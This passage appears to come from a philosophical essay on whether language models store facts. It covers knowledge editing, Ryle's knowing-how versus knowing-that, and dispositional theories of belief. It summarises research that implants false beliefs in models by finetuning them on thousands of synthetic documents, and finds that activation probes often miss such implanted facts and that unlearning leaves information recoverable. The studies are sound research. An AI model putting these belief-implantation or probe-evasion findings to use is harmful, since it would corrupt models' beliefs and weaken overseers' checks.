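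To get a clear standard of success, Hase and colleagues invented a world with 100,000 facts and trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on text about it. Some facts in this world make others more likely, as when where people studied affects their probable occupations. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities in line with the evidence, computed the answers a rational agent would give after each edit. The edits always succeeded, but when the new fact should have changed the answer to a second question about the same person, the edited model gave the right second answer only 1 per cent of the time.

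That figure depends on a debatable standard. Given where someone studied, the Bayesian model predicts their occupation only from what people with that education usually do, without using sentences in the training text that state this person's occupation directly. If you had read many times that someone was a film producer, you might reasonably still believe it after learning you were wrong about her university. Hase and colleagues also found that the edited model did not treat the new claim as true when a sentence explicitly called it true. But the model already handled words such as "true" and "not" badly before any editing, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of edits.

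An edit would be an odd way to change someone's mind, even if all the right consequences followed. A surgeon who altered a patient's brain so that she said "Lyon" instead of "Paris" would not have given her a reason to believe it. Her earlier belief about Paris could still have been an ordinary one, and so could whatever a model learned in training. The poor results of editing mostly concern what an edit inserts, so we should be careful about applying them to what the model had learned before.

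### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

Another way to change a fact is to train the model further on many documents that take the new fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied a version of this method called synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues had described earlier that year. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared the method with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a leading method for editing weights directly.

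Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models trained on the documents or given a persuasive prompt generally used it, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The comparison is a little unfair because AlphaEdit changes simple associations, and they wanted to implant detailed stories, so they had to break each story into many separate claims. However, adding more rewordings of the claims did not consistently improve AlphaEdit's results.

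The researchers then told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the implanted fact for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. In a separate test on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference. Implanted claims that contradict basic science were less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

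Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning. So direct questions alone can't distinguish an implanted fact from a role the model is playing.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting with training, by training a model on documents that agree with whatever fact appears in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model gave up the fact more easily under repeated challenge than models trained on documents about a single fact. When a new fact appears in the prompt, the weights only need to make the model ready to accept it. A model can therefore act on a fact that its weights don't hold, though it seems to defend the fact less well.

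Slocum and colleagues' last measure was a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the model's activations. After the model was trained on invented documents, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. It did the same for prompted models, which soon dropped the fact under pressure, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a lasting change. A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted facts, identified most of the false ones. It missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about events shortly before. Even when a probe detects a difference, the model need not disbelieve the fact, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on traces of that wording.

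Implanted facts typically began to appear in the model's answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number at 40,000 but made the documents more varied, the model did no better on direct questions but much better on indirect ones. A model can thus learn to state a fact without learning to use it. Varied documents might produce a single content that the model uses in many tasks, or many narrow dispositions that together cover more tasks. The oven code was very unlike the training documents, which makes the first explanation more plausible, but only a search of the weights could show whether the tasks share a component.

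Direct edits may be shallow because an ordinary rank-one edit fits the new value to a single statement, whereas training on documents requires the model to predict text in many situations where the fact matters. Their mathematical simplicity is probably not the reason, since Slocum and colleagues obtained strong results even with rank-one changes, as long as they trained on the documents ten times instead of once.

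### Answers that disappear and facts that remain

Unlearning methods are meant to remove private or dangerous information from a model completely. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested several of these methods on facts about 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King's year of birth. One method trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. After this training, the probability of the right answer fell by 58 per cent on direct questions, which resemble the training, but by 34 per cent on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5 per cent on multiple-choice questions.

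Another method trains the model to give a lower probability to the words of texts about a person. It reduced the probability of the right answer by 49 per cent for blanks and 20 per cent for multiple choice. Ye and colleagues explain that this training makes "1947" less probable after a question about King, but doesn't change the probability of the letter "A", which may be the right reply in multiple choice. Guessing can't account for such a small fall in multiple choice. With four options, a model that had been certain of the answer and then lost it completely would still give the right letter a probability of about 25 per cent, a fall of 75 per cent. Elhelo and colleagues, who found components specific to one fact in one task, likewise warn that unlearning aimed at one form of question may leave the answers to other forms intact.

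Ye and colleagues' own method makes a rank-one change that redirects one concept to another, so that the model treats "Stephen King" as if it meant, say, Donald Trump. This suppressed the right answers much more consistently across different forms of question. But it may remove even less, because the weights that connect King with 1947 could be untouched.

Ye and colleagues' results are a problem for anyone who equates what a model will say now with what its weights retain, but most people who think that weights hold only dispositions can explain them. Training a model to refuse may mask its disposition to give King's year of birth without removing it, just as packing stops a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile, and the multiple-choice questions bypass the mask.

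A harder case would be a model that fails every form of question. Suppose developers erase 100 people's birth years so thoroughly that no prompt brings them back. They then retrain the model on 50 of the years, and it starts giving the other 50 correctly. Nobody could work out those years from the first 50, so the weights must have retained information about them.

A dispositionalist can reply that the weights still grounded a disposition to *relearn* the years. Such dispositions are ordinary, since even an unmagnetized iron nail is disposed to become magnetic if stroked with a magnet. But any network is disposed to learn birth years if trained on them. The dispositionalist must claim more specifically that this network would recover King's year from training that never mentions King, while a network that had never learned it would not. Something in the weights specific to King's year must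 explain the difference.

What the weights kept might still not be a representation. For comparison, after most antibodies against a virus have disappeared from the blood, the body can still produce them quickly because it has kept cells specific to that virus, and we can explain this without saying that the cells represent the virus. Relearning would show that the weights had kept the information, but to show that they represent King's year of birth, a defender would also have to find that the model uses it as information about King.

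## Is a language model's factual knowledge knowing-how or knowing-that?

A critic could accept that a model's weights hold information about when Stephen King was born, and even call it knowledge, but deny that the weights represent the fact. People who know how to ride a bicycle usually can't state what they know, and they may have no facts about balance in mind. Perhaps a language model likewise knows how to continue text about Paris without knowing that Paris is the capital of France.

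### The chess player who knows every maxim

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he opposed the view, held by people he called intellectualists, that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition about what to do. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

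An intellectualist might say that the weak player only needs to think of the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle argued that this leads to a regress:

1. Suppose a move is intelligent only because the player first considered a suitable maxim.
2. People can consider maxims well or badly. For example, a player might think of advice about endgames during the opening.
3. So the player must have chosen the maxim intelligently, which on this theory requires considering another maxim, about which maxims to consider.
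4. Choosing that one intelligently requires yet another, and so on. Nobody could ever make an intelligent move.

Ryle borrowed a similar puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the original premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the conclusion.

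The regress is a good argument against the view that all skill consists in consulting propositions, but a weaker one against the view that skill consists in *knowing* them. The philosopher Carl Ginet's reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is that people leaving a room know they can open the door by turning the knob, and they act on this knowledge without thinking about it. If knowledge can guide an action without first being considered, the regress never starts. So some of a language model's weights might carry facts even though the model can't consult a stored statement at every step.

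### Skill as knowledge of a fact

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Bzdak (2008) quotes their example in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*. To know how to ride a bicycle, Hannah must know that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride one, and she must think of it under a "practical mode of presentation".

If a swimming teacher points to a swimmer and tells you that you could swim that way too, you may learn a truth about how you could swim and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson can answer this objection with their requirement of a practical mode, since you don't yet think of that way of swimming practically. Critics find the notion of a practical mode obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes the know-how it was supposed to explain.

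Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify practical modes by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into basic operations that the machine can execute, so a system that represents a task in this way can perform it. If Pavese is right, a structure that a system executes can also have content. Cummins, by contrast, held that a system doesn't represent the rules it merely executes.

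Anti-intellectualists usually say that knowing how is an ability or disposition. Bengson and Moffett explain in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action* that Ryle considered it a multi-track disposition that someone acquires through training and can improve. They also point out that abilities and dispositions, unlike beliefs, can't be true or false.

Another argument against intellectualism concerns luck. Charlie learns how to change a light bulb from a manual that its author deliberately filled with misleading instructions, but he happens to read a correct set. Most philosophers deny that a belief true by this sort of luck is knowledge. Yet Yuri Cath, who proposed the example, thinks Charlie knows how to change a bulb, so knowing how can't just be knowing that. Intuitions about such cases vary, and an experimental study had mixed results, so the example doesn't refute intellectualism.

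### Does a model know only how to continue text?

The best case for calling a language model's factual knowledge knowing-how begins with the fact that the model executes its weights and never reads them as statements about, say, France. The draft paper *Know How* quotes the psychologist David Rumelhart, a leading connectionist, as saying that in connectionist models "almost all knowledge is implicit in the structure of the device".

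Training also resembles practice more than instruction. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Ryle says that people learn skills gradually but can pick up truths relatively suddenly. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant a false fact in a model.

*Know How* proposes a definition of know-how that could apply to machines. Roughly, a system knows how to do a cognitive task if it uses a workable process that reliably gives the right outputs, and if the process is at least as reliable when its inputs are correct as it is in general. The second condition excludes success that comes from something other than the process. The paper gives the example of a nineteenth-century doctor who was famous for predicting hepatitis by feeling patients' tongues, but whose predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

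By this definition, language models surely have some know-how, but we need to specify which tasks they know how to do. As Williams's example of Poland moving its capital showed, the right answer for continuing text can be the wrong one for naming a capital.

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that deep neural networks produce know-how. People can show that they know how to play the piano by playing it, without giving reasons. Because networks are opaque, they generally don't produce "knowledge with a rationale", such as an astronomer's explanation of why day follows night. But lacking a rationale doesn't rule out knowing facts. The paper points out that a child who knows how to recognise her uncle will also know that the man in the armchair is her uncle. Most people could give no better rationale for believing that Paris is the capital of France than that they had heard or read it.

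The best case against treating a model's factual knowledge as knowing-how starts from the fact that its outputs can be false. A dive can be clumsy but not false, whereas "The capital of France is Lyon" is false however well it fits the surrounding text. False outputs alone show little about the weights, because a calculator with a faulty circuit can also display a false sum. What a model can do with a fact is better evidence. For example, a model with an implanted baking temperature used it in code for a smart oven, which a skill at completing sentences about cakes would not explain.

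Ryle proposed a similar test for knowing a *fact*. Suppose you once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it from a list. If someone tells you how far Nettlebed is from Henley, and you can't work out how far it is from Oxford or correct other people's false estimates, Ryle says we would deny that you still know the distance. He calls merely being able to recite the fact "museum-possession" of knowledge, and knowing how to use it to solve other problems "workshop-possession".

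For Ryle, knowing a fact already involves know-how, so a model's ability to answer questions about Paris should not be treated as an alternative to knowing that Paris is the capital of France. If the model can also use the fact to solve new problems and correct mistakes, it meets Ryle's requirement for possessing the fact. When a fact is inserted by editing the model's weights directly, the model can often state it but seldom reason from it, so it seems not to meet the requirement.

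### The kind of knowledge and the form of storage

The case for know-how runs two distinctions together. One is between kinds of knowledge, since people can know that something is so or know how to do something. The other is between forms of storage. A system stores something declaratively if it keeps a statement that it can read, and procedurally if it keeps a procedure that it executes. All four combinations are possible:

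| | The system reads a statement | The system executes a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of a fact** | A database entry gives Paris as France's capital | A program has an instruction to return "Paris" when the input is "France" |
| **Knowledge of how to do something** | A manual explains how to add | A circuit adds |

A manual can describe a skill, but a machine that stores the manual may be unable to follow it. An instruction to return "Paris" also needs a suitable system to carry it out. By Cummins's standard, that system knows the corresponding fact only if it can use the fact as a premise. A system that executes the instruction could still meet this standard, because another part of the program could use the answer in further reasoning.

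Cognitive scientists often treat the two distinctions as one. *Know How* cites a cognitive science textbook and the neuroscientists Neal Cohen and Larry Squire as examples. Part of the evidence comes from a patient known as HM, who could no longer form new memories of facts after surgeons removed his hippocampus and nearby parts of his brain. But over ten trials, he got better at tracing the outline of a star he could see only in a mirror.

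HM's case is good evidence that the brain has at least two systems for learning. But someone had to tell him what the task was before each trial, so his performance relied partly on facts. The separation of the systems also doesn't show that a procedure can never embody knowledge of a fact, especially in a machine with a very different design.

Some recent work on AI makes the same assumption. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) classifies a constant in a computer program as knowing that and an algorithm as knowing how. But a programmer could write an algorithm that returns the capital of any country, or store a recipe for omelettes as a constant.

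*InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests language models on the methods of expert investors. It argues that models trained on text can encode descriptions of Warren Buffett's criteria but can't reliably encode the procedure for applying them, because text is declarative and skill requires practice. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* concludes almost the opposite, but it applies the distinction between knowing-how and knowing-that to what a trained network can do, while *InvestPhilBench* applies it to the training text.

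The argument in *InvestPhilBench* is weak. Models practise predicting text throughout their training, and many later practise solving problems for rewards. Also, a manual could state some of what they reportedly fail to encode, such as the order of Buffett's steps and his reasons for rejecting an investment.

### From the capital to the river

Suppose someone asks a model which river runs through the capital of France. In the simplified picture of an MLP layer, one neuron makes "Paris" more probable when the input concerns France and capitals. Later layers, or the model's written reasoning, might then use "Paris" to reach "the Seine". If the neuron's weights had made "Lyon" more probable instead, we would expect the model to answer "the Rhône" or "the Saône".

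In this example, the storage is procedural, because the model executes the weights and never reads a statement in them. But the weights supply a premise about France. A critic can still say that only the activation for "Paris" is a premise and that the weights merely produce it. Calling the knowledge procedural doesn't settle this old dispute over whether executing a rule amounts to representing it.

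But a model might store its answer about the river separately, like the database with its own entry for embassies. Changing the weights that lead to "Paris" could help show whether it does. Classifying the model's knowledge as "knowing how" or "knowing that" would not help answer this question.

Models can also state what to do and then fail to do it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models from 2025 on problems about firms competing in a market where location matters. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 19 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the experimental condition, but carried one out in only 1 of 135. The paper compares this to Ryle's distinction between knowing-how and knowing-that, and the model resembles his well-informed but stupid chess player.

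GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, it described a correct strategy in 25.9 per cent of cases and carried one out equally often, though other figures in the paper suggest that these weren't always the same cases. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

Someone who thinks that language models have only know-how could say that GPT-4.1-mini knew how to describe strategies but not how to follow them. But this reintroduces the distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how as a distinction between two kinds of know-how. If a model knows how to state a fact correctly, answer questions about it and draw conclusions from it, it has much of what we ordinarily mean by knowing that something is so.

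### Would know-how be free of representations?

Stanley and Williamson argue that know-how is itself knowledge of a fact. If they are right, a model's weights might still represent something even if its knowledge of capitals is entirely know-how.

Stanley and Williamson's view doesn't help the defender show that a model stores a fact about Paris either. On their view, if a model knows how to continue text about Paris, it knows that a certain way of continuing such text is a way for it to do so, which is a fact about text rather than about France. It is also uncertain whether their account applies to language models, because they connect know-how with intentional action. A clown who tumbles on purpose, unlike a clumsy person who trips, uses knowledge of how to tumble.

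Rejecting intellectualism doesn't automatically help the critic. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington reverse Stanley and Williamson's view and treat knowing that as a form of knowing how. On their account, knowing that something is so is roughly knowing how to represent it, base the representation on the facts, use it to guide action when necessary, and store traces of it. They also think that nervous systems are full of representations. Their account shows that anti-intellectualists can accept inner representations, though they often distrust talk of them.

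Their account concerns animals that learn by interacting with their surroundings, so a defender would have to show that it also applies to a network that learned from text. If it does, a language model could have know-how *because* its weights hold traces of what it represents. A critic who disagrees needs a separate argument that this know-how works without representations.

Ryle might have objected to how both sides frame the question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney argues that modern writers misread him by treating the two phrases as names for different mental states. He used them in a technical sense, to attack the idea that acting intelligently requires first grasping truths. In ordinary speech, they are often interchangeable. If a puppy has learned to sit on command, we can say that it knows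 how to sit when told or that it knows that it should, without crediting it with two kinds of knowledge. Similarly, we could say that a model knows how to name France's capital or that it knows that the capital is Paris, whatever its weights contain.

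## Does a dispositional theory of belief remove the dispute?

According to one long-standing theory, believing something is just having the right dispositions. Ryle described the belief that some ice is dangerously thin in roughly this way. People who believe it will say so, and they will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. Someone who says that a language model has only a disposition to answer "Paris" usually means that it doesn't really believe anything about France. If Ryle was right, this doesn't follow from the model's having only dispositions, because a model with the right ones would have the belief, just as a glass that breaks easily is fragile.

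### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops Ryle's idea by comparing beliefs to personality traits. Hot-tempered people tend to respond angrily to small provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight, and having a hot temper is nothing more than matching that profile. Similarly, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the dispositions are mainly of three kinds:

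- behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering a beer to a thirsty guest
- cognitive, such as drawing the conclusion that there is beer in the house
- phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding no beer in the fridge

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. To believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the right respects, and what counts as enough depends on why we are asking. If a child has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were, we might say that she believes it when we want to predict her score on a quiz about dates, but we might not say so in other contexts.

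A missing response doesn't always count against a belief. Joe may not tell a thirsty guest about the beer in his fridge because he is stingy, but we would still say he believes it is there. Schwitzgebel gives no firm rule for which failures to excuse, but it helps to ask whether the failure is confined to special circumstances. Joe's is, because once the guest leaves, he behaves like anyone else who believes there is beer in the fridge. Similarly, a model's answer of "Lyon" can be excused if the model was told to answer every question wrongly.

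Some people only partly match the stereotype for a belief. Geraldine, for example, sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana and criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she is suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. She is confident one way in some situations and the other way in others, so she isn't simply unsure. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. He thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

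Forgetting can also produce in-between cases. Schwitzgebel could once recite an old telephone number, later needed a prompt, and expected he might eventually only be able to pick it out of a list. Language models that can recognise an answer but can't produce it are in a similar position. On this theory, we don't have to decide whether they believe the answer, as long as we can say what they will do with it.

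The theory therefore removes one objection to saying that models have beliefs, but it leaves a related one. A critic can still argue that a model has only dispositions like the tendency to complete one familiar sentence with "Paris", which is far too narrow to match the stereotype.

### A billion beliefs about beer

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues against representationalism, the rival theory that people believe something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. Schwitzgebel's target is an "industrial-strength" version in the spirit of Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. An extract, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), attributes four theses to this version, and a network's shared weights seem to lack what each thesis requires.

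| Thesis | What it requires | What shared weights seem to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A belief normally involves a stored representation with the same content | A separate item with the content that Paris is the capital of France |
| Discreteness | Apart from rare or brief exceptions, a representation is either there or not | A sharp boundary, since interference can weaken a stored answer by degrees |
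| Kinematics | Beliefs and desires interact because of their contents, and this produces rational actions and inferences | Stored items that interact with one another, since weights act only on activations |
| Specificity | An action or inference draws on particular stored representations and not on similar ones | An obvious way to tell which fact the network used, since many facts use the same weights |

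The theses are close to propositional modularity. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that, because propositional modularity fails in some networks, there might be no beliefs. Schwitzgebel draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that believing never required such tidy storage. In the blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he suspects that the picture of storing and retrieving sentence-like contents oversimplifies something far more complicated, and he compares the mind with the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems.

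Schwitzgebel's main example against presence is Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even without these beliefs about large numbers, she has beliefs about the beers' location, price, brand, container and so on. Nine such variables with ten values each give a billion combinations. If she stored only 1 per cent of these separately, she would need 10 million representations about the beer in her fridge.

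Representationalists usually answer that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs, such as the belief that four bottles of Lucky Lager are in the refrigerator door, and can quickly derive the rest. They call the derived beliefs "tacit", although in Dennett's terms they are *implicit*, because they follow from explicit ones.

Schwitzgebel objects that being able to derive something quickly is not enough for believing it. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people didn't believe it until they did the sum. Before that, they were only disposed to *come* to believe it. He also doubts that anyone could find out whether Cynthia stores "beer" and derives "Lucky Lager", or the other way round. Differences in response time, for example, might only reflect how long it takes to process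 the words.

The complaint about testing is weaker for language models, because researchers can change the weights behind one answer and see which other answers change. If changing a model's answer about Lucky Lager also changed its answers about beer, but changing those didn't change it, that would be some evidence that the model derives its answers about beer from its answer about Lucky Lager. Schwitzgebel's point about numbers is harder to answer, because no network could store a separate item for every number of beers that Cynthia doesn't have.

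### What explains the dispositions?

In 2018, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum replied to Schwitzgebel's earlier work. They accept that everyday talk of belief is often messy, but think that dispositions need an explanation and that stored representations provide the best one.

Their first argument is that a disposition can't cause behavior by itself. A glass's fragility doesn't break it without a blow, and a disposition to fetch a beer won't make anyone fetch one without some mental event. If the disposition's categorical basis does the causing, the dispositionalist has to say what that basis is. They argue that it can't be a particular area or type of area in the brain, because beliefs don't each correspond to such an area. That leaves mental representations, and a dispositionalist who takes those as the basis has accepted their theory.

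Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments. People sort playing cards faster, and with fewer mistakes, when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions produce the same pile. The difference makes sense if people represent each instruction in a form with parts, because the second representation contains two negations. In another experiment, subjects read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to notice it. They then responded faster to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 didn't speed up their response to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence of unconscious inference that depends on the form of a representation.

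They suggest that Geraldine stores both beliefs about her son in separate parts of her memory and uses them on different occasions. Someone who is gradually forgetting a name may still store it but have less and less access to it. This account is more informative than a list of what such people do, because it may explain why some failures go together. The idea that a model may have encoded a fact it can't recall relies on the same distinction between storage and access.

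The dispositionalist can agree that something explains the dispositions. In the 2022 post, Schwitzgebel says that his theory is compatible with stored representations. People would still count as believers because of their dispositions, not because of what produced those dispositions. He imagines an alien, Alpha-1, who goes to the fridge for beer, thinks "there's beer in the fridge" and is surprised to find none. He argues that we should say Alpha-1 believes there is beer in the fridge before we know anything about how its mind works.

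He then presents representationalists with a dilemma. If they count any system with the right dispositions as storing the representation, they are dispositionalists who use misleading language. If they instead make specific claims about how the mind stores beliefs, they risk being wrong, and the risk grows as the claims become more specific.

A theory of belief can do more than redescribe responses without requiring a sentence in the head. Evans, for example, requires that one state underlie a whole family of responses. As Schwitzgebel says, this is still an empirical claim that could be false, but that is true of any worthwhile explanation.

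The argument about causes also leaves out the possibility that the basis of a belief might be a structure such as a grid of weights, which produces the right activations for many different facts but is neither a brain area for that belief nor a representation of its content. The experiments don't rule this out. The card sorters had just heard their instructions and were following them, so the result is evidence about how people represent a task while doing it, and weaker evidence about how they store what they aren't thinking about. A network could likewise have structured activations without a separate part of its weights for each fact.

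Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also object that dispositions, unlike beliefs, can't be true or false. This seems to me their least worrying point. We pick out a stereotype by a proposition, such as that there is beer in the fridge. If there isn't any, people who match the stereotype have a false belief, whether or not there is a false sentence inside them. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) are less sympathetic to Schwitzgebel, and argue that neither his stereotypes nor the phenomenal and cognitive responses he adds revive dispositionalism.

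### Which dispositions would a language model need?

A model can have many of the behavioural and cognitive dispositions of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France. It can say so, correct a user who says Lyon, infer that the capital is on the Seine, and book a hotel in Paris if it has the tools. By this measure, the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted with thousands of documents came much closer to being beliefs than directly edited ones, because the models used them in other tasks and defended them.

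The phenomenal dispositions are a problem because a model that gives "Lyon" a low probability after "The capital of France is" hasn't thereby been shown to be disposed to feel surprised when it reads it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious experience, from wide dispositionalism, which includes it. A model without experiences could have beliefs under narrow dispositionalism, which has well-known defenders such as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories of belief it considers suggest that language agents, which are systems built around language models, can have beliefs.

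Schwitzgebel's theory is of the wide kind, which counts dispositions to have experiences. It makes no single disposition necessary, so a model that lacks this whole category might be an in-between case of belief. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified concept, belief*, to avoid questions about consciousness. Either way, consciousness has little to do with the dispute about weights, because a conscious being might have no separate store of facts, and a database has one without being conscious.

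### When the answers vary

A pattern of dispositions is only useful for prediction if its parts tend to occur together. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether they do. They gave models 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have kidney disease, transcripts of Werewolf (a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and pairs of conditions from social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets.

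Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 outputs by one number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. Suppose the number for a patient is 0.4. The model should then usually recommend a test if told to do so whenever the risk is above a third, but not if told to do so only when it is above a half. It should also usually recommend the test if told that missing a case is twice as bad as testing someone healthy, because that implies the same threshold of a third. The method allows for some randomness, but a higher number must always push a given decision in the same direction, because otherwise a single number could encode almost any behaviour.

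For the most capable models, a number inferred from some outputs predicted the other outputs well. The method usually ranked pairs of cases correctly, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. Using two numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models do, at least in settings like these.

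This is good evidence for the kind of belief a dispositionalist cares about, but it provides little evidence about storage. The details of each case were in the prompt, so the experiment mainly tested judgments the models formed on the spot. Also, 16 separate mechanisms could produce the same pattern if they all responded to the same features of a case. The number summarises behaviour, and calculating it didn't require finding it in the weights or activations.

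If a model's answers vary, it matters what they vary with. A model that answers two wordings of the same question differently departs from the stereotype, as Geraldine does, and there is no obvious excuse for the departure. Chalmers suggests treating such models as in-between believers, or as having beliefs only relative to a context. He thinks that giving the same wrong answer however the question is worded suggests a false belief. The theory can also accommodate variation between tasks. Schwitzgebel mentions drivers who know how far to turn the wheel to enter their own driveway but can't say how far. A model may have a similarly uneven set of dispositions if the components that serve a fact on one task don't serve it on others.

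Roles are more complicated, because we have to decide who the believer is. If an actor says on stage that the Earth is flat, we can ask him afterwards what he thinks. A model, however, is nearly always playing some role, even if only that of a helpful assistant. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the trained belief persisted when the models had no assigned role or a standard assistant's role, but the shift in belief was 44 to 88 per cent as large as in the original role.

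The percentages fit two descriptions. A dispositionalist can say that these models have the belief to a lesser degree outside the role, while a representationalist could say that they store it fully and that the role affects how easily they use it.

Smolin and Wilder add that a belief might belong to the trained model as a whole, to one persona, or to one instance, meaning the model together with the text it has processed so far. They let a model reason about a case, then had it continue several times from the same point and compared the results. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning progressed, so an instance can believe something that the underlying model does not. Such a belief can't be in the weights alone, because every instance has the same weights.

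### Standards for looking inside

Some philosophers would rather look for beliefs inside the model. Researchers can inspect a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that behaviour was a poor guide to what models believed, because models did little except produce text and there was no obvious way to reward them for honest bets. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour has since become more informative, even when the bets are imaginary.

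Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, something that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model does next. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** they fit together logically and survive rewording, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
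- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading them works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on them, so that switching a mark from true to false makes its answers worse in a suitable way.

Accuracy alone does not show that a probe is tracking truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that had classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had evidently picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth itself.

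Uniformity is the standard a dispositionalist has most reason to reject. Someone could have all the right dispositions about cities and numbers even if the two sets of dispositions depended on quite different inner states. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require inner representation, and they defend uniformity partly because it would help researchers read a model's beliefs on new subjects. They also allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in *some* sense.

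Even if a model met all four standards, the dispute about weights would remain. The standards apply to patterns of activation, like the features that sparse autoencoders find, and these patterns don't show what form the model's knowledge takes in the weights that produce them.

Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether a model represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He proposes a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that moving the queen will probably win, then the goal of moving the queen.

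Cynthia's problem arises here too. A system that believes one thing arguably also believes infinitely many things that follow from it, so no log could list them all. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes, or the most important ones. He also says propositional interpretability doesn't require a language of thought, or any design in which beliefs are basic parts. An entry in the log could therefore be correct even if no part of the weights corresponded to it.

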